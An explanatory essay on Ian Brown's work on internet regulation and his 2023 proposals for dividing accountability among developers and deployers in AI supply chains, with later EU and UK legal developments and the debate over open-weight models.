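# Ian Brown on accountability in general-purpose AI supply chains

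## Ian Brown's career and the argument of Regulating Code

Ian Brown is a British computer scientist who works on the regulation of the internet and, more recently, of artificial intelligence. Much of his writing is about people and firms that depend on technology another company controls.

A simple example of the problem in AI is a bank that buys a chatbot from a small software firm, which built it on a much larger company's language model. The chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a loan, and she loses money. The software firm sold the product but can't find or repair the fault, because it can't examine the data behind the model or retrain it. The model's maker might be able to find and repair the fault, but it has no contract with the customer and may never hear of her.

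The companies and people who supply the data, code, models and services in such a product make up its AI supply chain. Upstream means closer to the making of the model, and downstream means closer to the people the product affects. A developer trains or builds an AI system, and a deployer, like the bank, uses one. The large model in the example is a foundation model, also called general-purpose AI, because its makers trained it on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training on new data for a particular task. Often the downstream firm never holds a copy of the model and instead sends queries to the model on the owner's machines through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

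Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, such as a duty to test a model before sale, from ex post action, which follows harm, such as a lawsuit by the bank's customer. Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange information and use it. Brown (2020), in *The technical components of interoperability as a tool for competition regulation*, stresses that systems should be able to do this "even if they are from competing firms". For example, an email sent from one company's service arrives in another's.

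### Career

Brown completed his PhD in computer science at University College London in 2001, according to his profile at The Conversation. He was already active in digital rights groups. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Ian Brown* page lists trusteeships at four of them, starting in 1998, including Privacy International and the Open Rights Group. He joined the institute, a department of Oxford University, as a research fellow in July 2007, became Professor of Information Security and Privacy in July 2014, and left two years later.

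Brown has consulted for the United Nations, the Council of Europe, BT and JP Morgan, and has been an expert witness before the European Court of Human Rights. He and Peter Sommer wrote a 2010 report on systemic cybersecurity risk for the OECD, according to Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation whose cybersecurity team he later joined. After Oxford, he was also Principal Scientific Officer at the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to his about:intel biography. He has since held a visiting chair at the Centre for Technology and Society of FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, according to the conference organiser CPDP. The chair is part of a project on digital policy in the BRICS countries, as CyberBRICS's *Ian Brown* page shows.

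### Code and the five hard cases

*Regulating Code*, which Brown wrote with Chris Marsden, then a law professor at Essex, came out on 22 March 2013. The University of Essex's *Essex and Oxford researchers call for better approach to internet regulation* (2013) explains "code" as the hardware and software behind the internet. Brown and Marsden's own phrase is "the technological environment of the Internet". They build on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued that code regulates people much as law does. For example, software can prevent people from copying a file whether or not a statute forbids it. Brown and Marsden add that governments and companies can also regulate the code, and should do so where it threatens fundamental rights.

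They test this on five "hard cases": privacy and data protection, copyright, censorship, social networks, and net neutrality (the principle that network operators should not block or favour particular traffic). In all five, in their words, "self-regulation has had a limited effect in producing key public goods", a passage Martin (2014) quotes in her review of the book for *Business Ethics Quarterly*. Because the cases all come from areas where self-regulation has had little effect, they can show how it fails but not how often.

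*Regulating Code* examines each of its five cases in the same order, which Burri (2014) sets out in a review. It starts with the policy environment, meaning the technology's social impact, the market failures and the rights at stake. It then asks what kind of code is involved and whether it sits in a telecoms company's network, in a device, or in a service such as Facebook that runs on top. It goes on to the institutions and interests behind existing policy, and ends with outcomes, which it judges by transparency, enforcement, interoperability and efficiency. A later chapter compares the five cases. Throughout, *Regulating Code* asks whether governments have moved from "sledgehammer" prohibitions to rules that work technically and that people can accept as legitimate.

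Brown and Marsden are mostly critical of copyright regulation, for instance. Hughes reports in *Book Review* that they fault American and European lawmakers for "regulating the machine" instead of market behaviour, and for leaving too little room for later inventions.

The social networks case bears most on Brown's later work. As Facebook's place in social life grew, its users could learn little about company policy, and a network effect made it hard to leave, since each person stays because the others do. Privacy is the main right at stake.

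The relevant code is at the application layer, where Facebook decides what its privacy settings allow and which outside programs may call its API. Those decisions constrain both users and rival developers.

Advertisers gain from weaker privacy, and Burri notes Brown and Marsden's finding that users' own attempts at rule-making held up badly under that pressure. Public regulators were not strong either. Facebook had chosen Ireland's data protection authority as its European supervisor. *Regulating Code: Towards a Prosumer Law* (2013), an SCL article Brown and Marsden wrote alongside the book, recounts that the authority had moved from Dublin to the town of Portarlington in 2006 and lost its expert staff. The authority did audit Facebook in spring 2012 and demanded changes on at least nine counts. In the United States, Facebook and Google both accepted privacy audits for twenty years.

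Audits of this kind may improve a company's conduct, but they do not address lock-in. To address it, *Regulating Code* argues that competition authorities "should impose ex ante interoperability requirements upon dominant social utilities". Adam Thierer quotes the sentence in a critical review for Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology. The book cites as precedents duties to carry others' content, duties to disclose API interfaces, and the interconnection terms that American regulators set for AOL and Time Warner when instant messaging looked likely to fall under one company's control.

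### Co-regulation

The five cases suggest to Brown and Marsden that neither industry nor government should write the rules alone. Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, describes their preference as multi-stakeholder co-regulation, organised around what code does rather than national territory. Co-regulation is legally backed rule-making that the state shares with industry and often with users' groups. The legal backing matters to Brown and Marsden, who say in a line that Thierer quotes that "fudging with nudges" needs reinforcement from "the reality of regulation and coregulation".

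How much state involvement Brown and Marsden want depends on the case. In a 2013 interview with Savirimuthu in *Our Digital Futures*, they said that privacy and freedom of expression call for more of it. They were also scathing about "lazy versions" of the multi-stakeholder process, which well-funded industry representatives capture as they travel from one continent to the next. Their example was Do Not Track, a proposed web standard that would let people refuse tracking by advertisers. The World Wide Web Consortium was negotiating the standard, and Brown and Marsden said that advertising interests were doing all they could to block it and that stronger intervention by regulators might be necessary. The example counts against any version of co-regulation in which the state's threat to legislate is not credible.

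Marsden was still defending the approach four years later. In *Not Being Evil*, a column on the book's blog, Marsden (2017) concedes that industry self-regulation with oversight by users and governments is "messy and unprincipled", but he prefers it because he expects the alternative to be direct and often draconian state control.

### Prosumer law

The word "prosumer" combines "producer" and "consumer". Brown and Marsden called it "an ugly word" when Savirimuthu asked about it, but they wanted a name for the growing number of people who blog, remix and upload as well as read. They use "prosumer law" to mean regulation that protects such people in both roles, mainly by giving them real alternatives.

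The SCL article applies it to Google and Facebook. Competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic had been investigating Google since 2010. One complaint was that Google favoured its own products in search results. Another was that a site could not refuse one particular use of its pages without giving up all its traffic from Google. Brown and Marsden preferred that the authorities order changes to the code rather than impose fines of billions of euros or break companies up. They wanted Google to make its search results neutral. They also wanted it to let sites opt out of single uses, which they thought a fairly trivial amendment by Google's standards.

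The finer opt-out is the simpler of the two demands, since an engineer could write it from a one-page specification. Neutral search requires somebody to decide what a neutral ranking is, and the article gives no test for that. The European Commission fined Google in 2017 over the links between its search engine and its shopping service, eight years, by Marsden's count, after the problem first came under investigation. That delay bore out the authors' doubts about waiting for ex post enforcement, though it is unclear whether an order to rewrite code would have survived Google's lawyers any better.

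Brown and Marsden's main demand for Facebook was interoperability. In January 2013 the company cut off a new social search app from the Russian firm Yandex within three hours of its launch, and also closed its friend-finding API to Twitter's video app Vine and the messaging app Voxer. Brown and Marsden compared this to telecoms companies blocking services in breach of net neutrality rules. They welcomed the stronger data protection law then under discussion in the EU, but held that data portability, a right to take one's data away, would not be enough. They argued that users needed interconnection more than "the theoretical possibility to move data".

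The article spends only a few lines on this, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Someone who leaves Facebook with a complete archive of photos and messages still cannot reach the friends who stayed. Interoperability would let her write to them from the new service without their having to move. Economists have since made the same point about the portability right in the EU's Digital Markets Act. A policy brief from the think tank Bruegel finds that the right does little to help competition among social networks, because users cannot coordinate a move with all their friends.

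### Objections from reviewers

Thierer accuses Brown and Marsden of treating interoperability as an almost unqualified good. He argues that nobody can know the right amount in advance, so firms should experiment with open and closed systems and let the market decide between them. The iPhone and many video games came from closed systems. He adds that mandates may even entrench the dominant firm, and cites the Kingsbury Commitment, an early American deal on telephone interconnection that he says helped AT&T tighten its hold on the industry. He also disputes Brown and Marsden's premise that Facebook's monopoly was "now durable", pointing to the collapse of MySpace and to the millions who managed with Twitter, LinkedIn or Google+.

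The authors had already conceded part of this. Thierer quotes their statement that mandated interoperability is "neither necessary in all cases nor necessarily desirable", and the duty they propose applies only to dominant firms. The remaining dispute is whether a regulator can tell durable dominance from a passing lead. The authors' guess about Facebook has held up better than his. Bruegel describes the dominance of certain personal social networks as notably resilient and lists Google+ among the challengers that failed. This does not answer the Kingsbury objection, because a badly designed mandate can make even a durable dominant position worse.

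Thierer's other main criticism concerns capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He thinks capture grows with the scope of the law, so the remedy is less law. Brown and Marsden take capture just as seriously. They told Savirimuthu that legislators had repeatedly fallen to special interests, and that they had therefore relied on "lighter-touch" tools from competition and consumer law. Thierer has the stronger case here, because it is not obvious why those tools should be safer. Brown and Marsden's own SCL article reports experts' view that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces both kinds of law, had just let Google off very lightly.

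Burri, who admires the book, also doubts that interoperability always helps innovation. She cites an earlier essay by Thierer on this point, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Her own criticisms are that some twenty pages per case leave little room for counter-arguments, and that the authors treat human rights as a single block although rights often conflict. Interoperability could be added as an example of such conflict, since a user who moves her contacts to a rival service also moves information about her friends, who may not have agreed.

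Martin argues that *Regulating Code* goes too far in likening a company's control over its users to state censorship, because only the state can coerce. She also finds that the book neglects what users do for themselves, for instance with Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. And she asks why transparency, enforcement, interoperability and efficiency should be the measure of success. She could have taken this question further, because if interoperability is one of the tests, a market without it fails partly by definition. The finding that more interoperability would have helped is therefore less informative than it looks. The argument about social networks still holds, because lock-in is a harm one can describe without mentioning interoperability. The argument for applying the same remedy in all five areas is weaker.

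Powell regrets that the strong claims about human rights do not run through the whole book, and Hughes regrets that it contains little about Brazil, Russia, India and China. Brown later held posts in Africa and in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, one of the countries Hughes names.

### What Brown kept

In 2020, Brown returned to interoperability and ex ante rules with a detailed proposal for competition law. He wrote *Interoperability for competition regulation* to help civil society and parliamentary groups form positions on the coming EU legislation, and he thanks Marsden, among others, for advice. The paper deals with large platforms and competition, a much narrower scope than that of *Regulating Code* (2013), which also had chapters on copyright and censorship. Marsden was the one who kept the prosumer label, using it in the title of his 2018 article on the long history of regulating networks,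 *Prosumer law and network platform regulation*. In a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown considered the position of the software firm with the faulty chatbot and asked which company along an AI supply chain should answer for which risk.

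## How Brown would divide responsibility along an AI supply chain

The bank customer who got bad advice about her loan could blame the bank, the software firm or the model's maker. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) gives regulators four principles for dividing responsibility among such companies. They concern the information companies pass along the chain, their incentives to reduce risks, their ability to fix faults, and the contracts between them. Broadly, he would give each duty to the company best able to carry it out, which is often the model's maker for faults in the model and the deployer for problems arising from a particular use.

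### A rapid review for UK regulators

Brown wrote for policymakers in the UK, which in 2023 relied on existing laws and on separate regulators for finance, medicine and other sectors. They focused mostly on companies that sell AI products and services. Brown was concerned that these companies often need information and repairs from suppliers further up the chain.

The paper is a rapid literature review. Brown searched academic databases by keyword and found further sources by snowball sampling, in which one lead supplies the next. His leads came from conversations with experts in AI supply chains and risk management. Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute made substantive contributions. Brown had support from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the BRAID programme at the University of Edinburgh, and a research programme at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and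 Sport, where he used to work. UKRI also supplied the initial hypotheses and specified the outputs.

Many of the views in the paper are other people's, often quoted directly. The scenarios are theoretical, so they can illustrate the four principles but can't show how well the principles work in a real dispute.

### What is ordinary about AI supply, and what is not

Brown finds that AI supply chains have much in common with other supply chains. Training large models, like mining, is expensive and has economies of scale, so few companies can do it. AI developers also depend on other people's software. One analysis he cites found that Caffe, a framework for building AI models, depended on more than 130 libraries. A flaw in another common library, numpy, could crash applications that used it.

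Brown uses gold as his example of a supply chain that failed. Brazilian federal police found in 2021 that companies had been taking gold illegally from Kayapó indigenous land since 2015, and some of it may have ended up in phones and Xbox consoles despite supplier codes of conduct. Apple told reporters that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refiners since 2009, while Google ruled out one independent audit scheme. Brown compares tracing gold with datasheets for AI, which record what data a developer used and where it came from. The comparison is also a warning that a datasheet may be no more effective than a code of conduct if nobody checks it.

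More distinctively, AI models change quickly, and their makers struggle to specify exactly what they will do. Companies may also keep them opaque to protect trade secrets. The maker of a gunshot detection system used by American police kept the system's inner workings secret even in court cases, according to an Associated Press investigation that Brown cites. A small change by one supplier can also affect people who have never heard of that supplier.

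All this aggravates the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that Helen Nissenbaum described a form of this problem for computer systems in 1996. At that time, vendors typically sold copies of their software on physical media. Many suppliers now keep the software on their own machines and sell access to it, so they can alter a component after a customer has built a product on it.

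### Seven configurations

Brown takes seven basic types of supply chain from Engler and Renda's *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). He renumbers them and sorts them into systems built in-house, systems that rely on an API, and systems that one company builds or fine-tunes for another. The table follows his order. Its last column is partly an inference from his descriptions.

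| Group | Configuration | Who controls the model | Who can fix a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | One company builds and uses its own system | That company | That company |
| API | A company combines components from several suppliers and sells the result | Each supplier controls its own component | The supplier of the faulty component |
| API | A company sends queries to another company's model | The developer | The developer |
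| For a customer | A developer builds a system to order | Mainly the deployer | Often the developer, if the contract requires it |
| For a customer | A deployer buys a complete system and trains it further on its own data | Both, in part | The deployer for its own training, the developer for the original model |
| For a customer | A deployer does the same, with direct access to the model | Mainly the deployer | The deployer, if it has the skills |
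| For a customer | A deployer buys code and trains its own model | The deployer | The deployer for the model, the developer for the code |

Brown makes several of these conditional on the company keeping its skilled staff after launch. Without them, a deployer may have the right to retrain a model but no one who knows how to do it.

Engler and Renda classified the chains and also recommended that EU law discourage some of them for high-risk uses, including API access to general-purpose models, because the seller of the final product could not fully observe or control it. Brown mostly takes the arrangements as given and asks how to divide duties within them, though a regulator might do better to rule some of them out.

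### Transparency

In Brown's scenario for transparency, a deployer buys a complete AI system from a developer and trains it further on its own data. If the system then goes wrong, either company's training could be the cause. The deployer therefore needs to know how the developer trained and tested the original model. A datasheet or a model card (a similar document about the model itself) could provide that information. Brown thinks the deployer could take on more of the responsibility if these documents were good enough.

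Deployers also need a way to report faults upstream, and developers need to warn customers when they change or withdraw a model. Brown cites research that recommends saving time-stamped versions of a system so that investigators can examine the version in use when harm occurred.

One of Brown's firmest conclusions is that governments should standardise transparency documents and make them a legal requirement for AI sold in the UK. He accepts that people may do nothing with the information.

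### Incentives

In a study that Brown quotes, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners. The practitioners consistently acknowledged harms but almost always saw addressing them as someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team. This suggests why a model card may change little, since the developer who fills it in may see dangerous uses as the customer's responsibility. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

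Brown therefore suggests that regulators treat the supply chain as a value chain, looking at what each company contributes and gains. This helps show where a penalty or reward would have the most effect. In his scenario, a developer sells code to a company that uses it to train its own model. A regulator could require the deployer to make sure that both companies have assessed the risks, or require the developer to sell only to customers who agree to test the finished system. Either requirement would need legal authority, and Brown notes that the deployer will probably be in the UK while the developer may not be.

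### Efficacy

Brown uses "efficacy" to mean the ability to find a risk and act on it. In his scenario, a deployer uses a model through a limited API. Only the developer can change the model or its data, and it can also monitor customers and block some uses. Brown says a regulator with the necessary powers could make the developer primarily responsible.

Brown does not think that developers can do everything. He quotes an open letter in which European civil society groups opposed moving all the duties downstream but thought deployers were best placed to provide human oversight and to test a system for its particular use. Oversight can be ineffective, however. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and steps in only when one produces a flagged answer. The therapist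 gets the blame when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it.

Brown's legal precedent is *MacPherson v Buick*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1916. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. He was injured when a wheel that Buick had bought from another firm collapsed. The court ruled that Buick could not sell the car without putting its parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Commentators Brown cites stress that neither the driver nor the dealer had any real control over how Buick made the car.

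The ruling helps the bank's customer because it shows that a company can owe a duty to someone it has no contract with. It is less clear which company in her case corresponds to Buick. The software firm assembled the chatbot, as Buick assembled the car, but it can't inspect the model the way Buick could inspect the wheel. A court that followed the analogy closely might give the firm a duty it could not carry out.

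### Contracts

Brown writes that companies that sell products containing AI will generally bear the legal liability for them, and will then look to their suppliers for a share of the cost. A contract can settle in advance who tests, monitors and repairs the system. In Brown's scenario, a developer builds a system to order for another company, which deploys it and watches for errors. The contract obliges the developer to fix the errors that the deployer reports.

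This works best when the parties have similar bargaining power. Upstream suppliers are often much larger than their customers, and Brown warns that small and medium-sized firms may be unable to negotiate, as already happens with cloud services. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers offer most customers a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract, disclaim liability for what happens when people use the service, and reserve the right to change or cancel it. A small firm can therefore be held responsible for a model that its supplier is free to change.

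Brown suggests that regulators issue guidance on AI contracts, as Japan's government has done. This is a mild remedy, because a small firm that knows which clauses to ask for still has no way to get them. He also cites a stronger remedy, the Biden administration's plan to stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract.

### When the principles conflict

Brown does not rank his principles, and they can conflict. Suppose the bank's chatbot began giving wrong advice after the model's maker updated the model. Only the maker can repair the model. The bank may have the strongest incentive to act, because it faces a regulator and an angry customer, while the software firm may have to pay under the contract.

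*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to resolve some of these conflicts by separating four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. The bank can switch off the chatbot while the model's maker repairs it, and the customer can claim compensation from whichever company the law makes liable. The regulator no longer has to pick a single responsible company, though it still has to decide who ultimately pays.

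Hopkins and colleagues apply this to an imaginary hospital. Doctors dictate notes to a transcription model, which updates patients' records, and a separate model uses the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. An update makes the transcription model more accurate overall but less accurate on a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then misses some high-risk patients. Several hospitals stop using it, and its maker loses money because of another company's update.

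In this hypothetical case, what happens next depends on the market. If one company owns the whole chain, it can trace and repair the fault more easily, but it may be unwilling to do so because it has little reason to admit the fault. Hospitals may also be unable to refuse one part of the package. In a competitive market, a hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but that may not help if the new model relies on the same faulty transcription.

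Brown's scenarios suggest an order of priority, though he never states one. A regulator could use efficacy to decide which company should hold a duty, use transparency and incentives to make that company act, and let contracts fill in the details without moving the duty to another company. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses different principles (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability), with the overarching rule that more control should bring more responsibility.

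This order is little help when the company in control is abroad. Brown says only that regulators may find it easier to influence suppliers in their own jurisdiction. They could also act through the domestic buyer. In Brown's example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could demand that a bank's mortgage system treat applicants fairly, so the bank would have to work with its suppliers all the way up the chain. A large bank might manage this, but a small firm would again depend on the goodwill of a supplier that doesn't need its business.

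### How much each company can see

Dividing responsibility by efficacy only works if some company is well placed to deal with each risk. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that there always is one. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The developer knows how it trained the model but not everything people will use it for, while the deployer knows what it uses the model for but not how it was trained. A reliable risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases nobody can do one.

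The chain may also change from one use to the next. A camera system that detects a face might send the image to a second company's recognition service, whose result might trigger an alert from a third. Model cards describe the parts but not the connections between them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies, or making AI providers check who their customers are, as banks do. They expect customer checks to reveal only a step or two of the chain.

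Brown quotes their paper repeatedly, and Singh commented on his drafts, so their paper is not an independent check on his. But they are less hopeful than he is about how much documents can do.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez, who are updating their own 2021 framework, put more weight on monitoring after release. They also want users to answer for misuse, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Monitoring is a sensible response to the accountability horizon because it doesn't require anyone to foresee every use. Their idea that accountability is "composable", with each company vouching for its own part and the assurance passing down the chain, is less convincing. Cobbe and colleagues point out that guarantees for separate components may not hold once somebody combines them. For example, the hospital's transcription model got better on average but still disabled the sepsis model.

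### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. The many hands problem has already prompted calls for strict liability, according to the legal site Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper. Brown quotes the legal scholar Anat Lior, who considers it the best regime for harm caused by AI, but he does not clearly endorse it.

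Making one company liable would spare the bank's customer from having to find out which of three companies made the mistake. It would also give that company a reason to press its suppliers for better information. But the law still has to choose the company, and the Jotwell reviewer warns that it may be impossible to tell which company, or combination of companies, caused a given output. She adds that rules aimed at the dominant providers could protect them from new competitors.

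The EU has moved towards strict liability since Brown wrote. In 2023 it was considering an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system suspected of causing damage to disclose evidence. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and counts software as a product. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and so can the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, which partly solves the problem of the foreign supplier. The directive would not help the bank's customer even if she lived in the EU, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

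### UK regulators in late 2026

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has answered Brown's question fairly directly. Data protection law distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who act on a controller's instructions and have fewer duties. *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, part of the ICO's December 2024 response to a consultation, states that a company's role depends on the control it actually has, whatever the contract says. The developer of a closed model has usually chosen the training data, design and safeguards before any customer uses it. The ICO therefore thinks that developer and deployer will often be joint controllers, each responsible for the parts it influences.

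Developers objected that they are only processors once a customer deploys their model. One technology company wanted clear contracts instead of joint control, while an industry body feared that the stronger party would push its duties onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position and also rejected the argument that developers are processors when they use customers' data to improve their own models. The consultation drew only 16 responses from organisations, so it is weak evidence of opinion across the industry. The ICO's reasoning is close to Brown's principle of efficacy, and it prevents a large developer from escaping its role through standard terms.

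Buyers also remain responsible. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the rules on automated decisions apply to the organisation that uses an AI output to make a decision about a person, even if it bought the tool. ICO research found that many employers with automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and several did not realise it.

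Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027, after which courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The ICO also plans guidance for organisations that buy AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

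The ICO can act only where personal data is involved, and other regulators have their own limits. Brown gives the example of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and includes another company's voice recognition model. The medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the ICO deals with patients' data, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital's care. If the voice model starts to mishear doctors, the fault may concern all three, and they would need to agree which of them should pursue the model's maker.

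## Who answers for foundation models, closed and open

The hospital's lung tool already concerns three regulators, and a foundation model may be part of hundreds of tools in many fields. Brown gives three reasons this makes responsibility harder to assign. The developer can't foresee everything customers will do with the model, so it can't guard against every risk. Many more sectoral regulators have to examine the model's uses. And a single mistake by the developer, for example in the training data, can cause errors in all the products that depend on the model.

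These reasons support different policies. If one fault can spread to hundreds of products, it is most efficient for the developer to fix it once. But if the developer can't foresee how a bank or school will use its model, the bank or school has to assess that use. Because several regulators are involved, they have reason to coordinate, though Brown doesn't say how.

The European civil society groups Brown quotes wrote that "any failure present in the foundation will be present in the downstream uses". This is probably too strong, because a model's weakness in Portuguese won't harm a product that only handles English, and fine-tuning may correct some faults. Fine-tuning may also add faults, so products need testing even when the underlying model has already been tested.

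### The recruitment example

Brown considers a case where a developer builds a foundation model and related tools from its own data, public and scraped data, and open-source models. A recruitment software firm uses its clients' data to fine-tune a version of the model through an API. Employers and recruitment agencies buy the finished service to help decide which applicants to hire.

Brown would require the developer to test the model for bias and poor performance, because only the developer has the necessary access. The developer might check whether the model describes the same career differently when only the person's name changes. It would then give the results to the software firm in a model card.

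The software firm would have similar duties for its own fine-tuning. If its clients have mostly hired men as engineers, fine-tuning on their records could bias the tool toward men, even if the original model had passed every test. The developer might never know what was in those records.

Employers must have regard to the employment code of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces British discrimination law. Brown wants deployers to take some responsibility for how they use a system, but he doesn't specify a test for employers. An employer could check whether the tool rejects one group of its applicants unusually often. A small employer with twenty applicants would learn little from this, so it would be better for the software firm to pool results from all its clients.

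The applicant can't test anything and may know only that she didn't get the job. She depends on two regulators, the EHRC and the ICO, and the companies could show them the model card and datasheet.

In Brown's example, the foundation model's developer also maintains the documents for the fine-tuned version, although the software firm chose the fine-tuning data. It would make more sense for each company to document its own training.

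### Three views of where the duties belong

The civil society groups wanted the model's developer to have substantial duties and opposed moving them all downstream to companies that often lack the skills and access to change a model. Brown also quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who says such a move shifts the burden from the companies best placed to reduce the risks to those least able to. Engler and Renda worried that if the law exempted general-purpose models, companies would have an incentive to build and sell them in ways that left the obligations to their customers.

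Google told the European Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", which implies that the law should focus on high-risk uses. Microsoft argued that regulating the models would hurt startups and small firms, though the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small firms, disagreed. Both companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the argument for focusing on uses doesn't depend on that interest. The same model can write birthday poems and rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List similarly proposed limited transparency duties for developers and a duty to manage risks for companies that use the models in high-risk applications. Widder and Nafus's interviews also give this view some support, since developers could lose track of what a client did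 with a system after the first prototype.

Brown is closest to those who would share duties according to capacity. For foundation models, he suggests this may make the developer responsible for data quality and evaluation. He wants risks assessed in advance and actual uses regulated afterwards. He doesn't expect developers to prevent all misuse, and quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler's comparison with content moderation, which stops only some of the banned material.

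The main disagreement is about who can detect and repair which faults. Nobody disputes that only the developer of a closed model can retrain it, or that the employer knows most about the job. But neither Brown nor the people he quotes have figures on whether most serious faults begin in the model, which would favor the civil society groups' case, or in its use, which would favor Google's.

As with the bank's chatbot, the company that hears of a fault may be unable to fix it, so Brown calls transparency "necessary but not sufficient". He thinks that to fix problems, downstream companies need information about the model's data, architecture and weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds). In 2023 they often couldn't get it, as OpenAI and Google had just refused to disclose details of the architecture and data behind GPT-4 and Bard.

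### The release scale

How much a downstream company can see and repair depends on how the developer releases the model. Brown takes a scale of release methods from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The last column of this table is partly an inference from his account.

| Release method | Examples from 2023 | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher | All use, because the model stays in-house |
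| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2 | When outsiders get more capable versions |
| Hosted on the developer's site | ChatGPT, Midjourney | Filters, monitoring, updates and withdrawal |
| API | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Much the same, although customers build their own products |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT | Little apart from the terms of the licence |
| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM, EleutherAI's GPT-J | Almost nothing after release |

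Outsiders can audit the more open models, towards the bottom of the table, more easily, but developers are less able to prevent their misuse. Some licences prohibit harmful uses, though Brown thinks it is unclear how well they work. Hosted models can also be misused, because researchers have found ways around their controls.

Brown concludes that the more control a developer has over a model's design and use, the more responsibility it should bear. This is sensible for a hosted model, but it could reward a developer for giving up control. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so the decision to publish is its last chance to prevent some kinds of harm. A warning Brown quotes from the US Federal Trade Commission fits this case better. The agency says companies should consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and ask whether the risk is so high that they "shouldn't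 offer the product at all". Applied to open models, this approach would give developers demanding duties before release and few afterwards.

The scale can also make openness look simpler than it is. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Most well-known open models include only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

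Open weights would help the recruitment firm. It could retrain the model itself, which would make faults easier to fix. It could also keep the same version for as long as it liked, so an unannounced update couldn't change how the tool ranked people. But it still couldn't search the original training data for the source of a bias.

### Whether to restrict open publication

Brown values open models because they spread power beyond a few large companies and let outside researchers study how the technology works. He doubts that legal limits on publishing them would do much good, for three practical reasons. Without an international agreement, which he finds hard to imagine, developers in other countries would keep publishing. The methods and data for training models would continue to circulate freely. And limits would slow research, including research into preventing harm, especially outside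 the largest companies. He also points out that limits would raise free expression problems, particularly under the US Constitution.

Brown cites encryption as a precedent. The United States and its allies tried to control the spread of encryption software in the 1980s and 1990s, and failed for similar reasons. He admits the comparison is imprecise, because large AI models take far more resources to create.

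People who favour limits can base their best argument on that admission. One skilled programmer could write encryption software, but only a few companies can train a leading model, and governments know where to find them. Even a temporary limit could be useful, because a few months' delay could give software makers time to fix weaknesses that the newest models have found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested licensing models above a capability threshold, although Brown notes that Altman didn't say what it should be.

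The risk is also easier to demonstrate than it was in 2023, when Brown cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who knew of no documented malicious use of the capable open text generators then available. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on several releases of the Firefox browser in a 2026 study. This shows a dangerous ability rather than actual misuse, but it weakens any argument that open models aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

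Events have supported Brown's political forecast. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not have covered the strongest open model, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The gap between open and proprietary models

How much time a limit could gain depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Brown did not settle whether this gap would narrow or widen, but he quoted an internal note, allegedly leaked from Google, that described it as "closing astonishingly quickly".

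By late 2026 the best open model was about three months behind proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) identified the first public proprietary model to match each major open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

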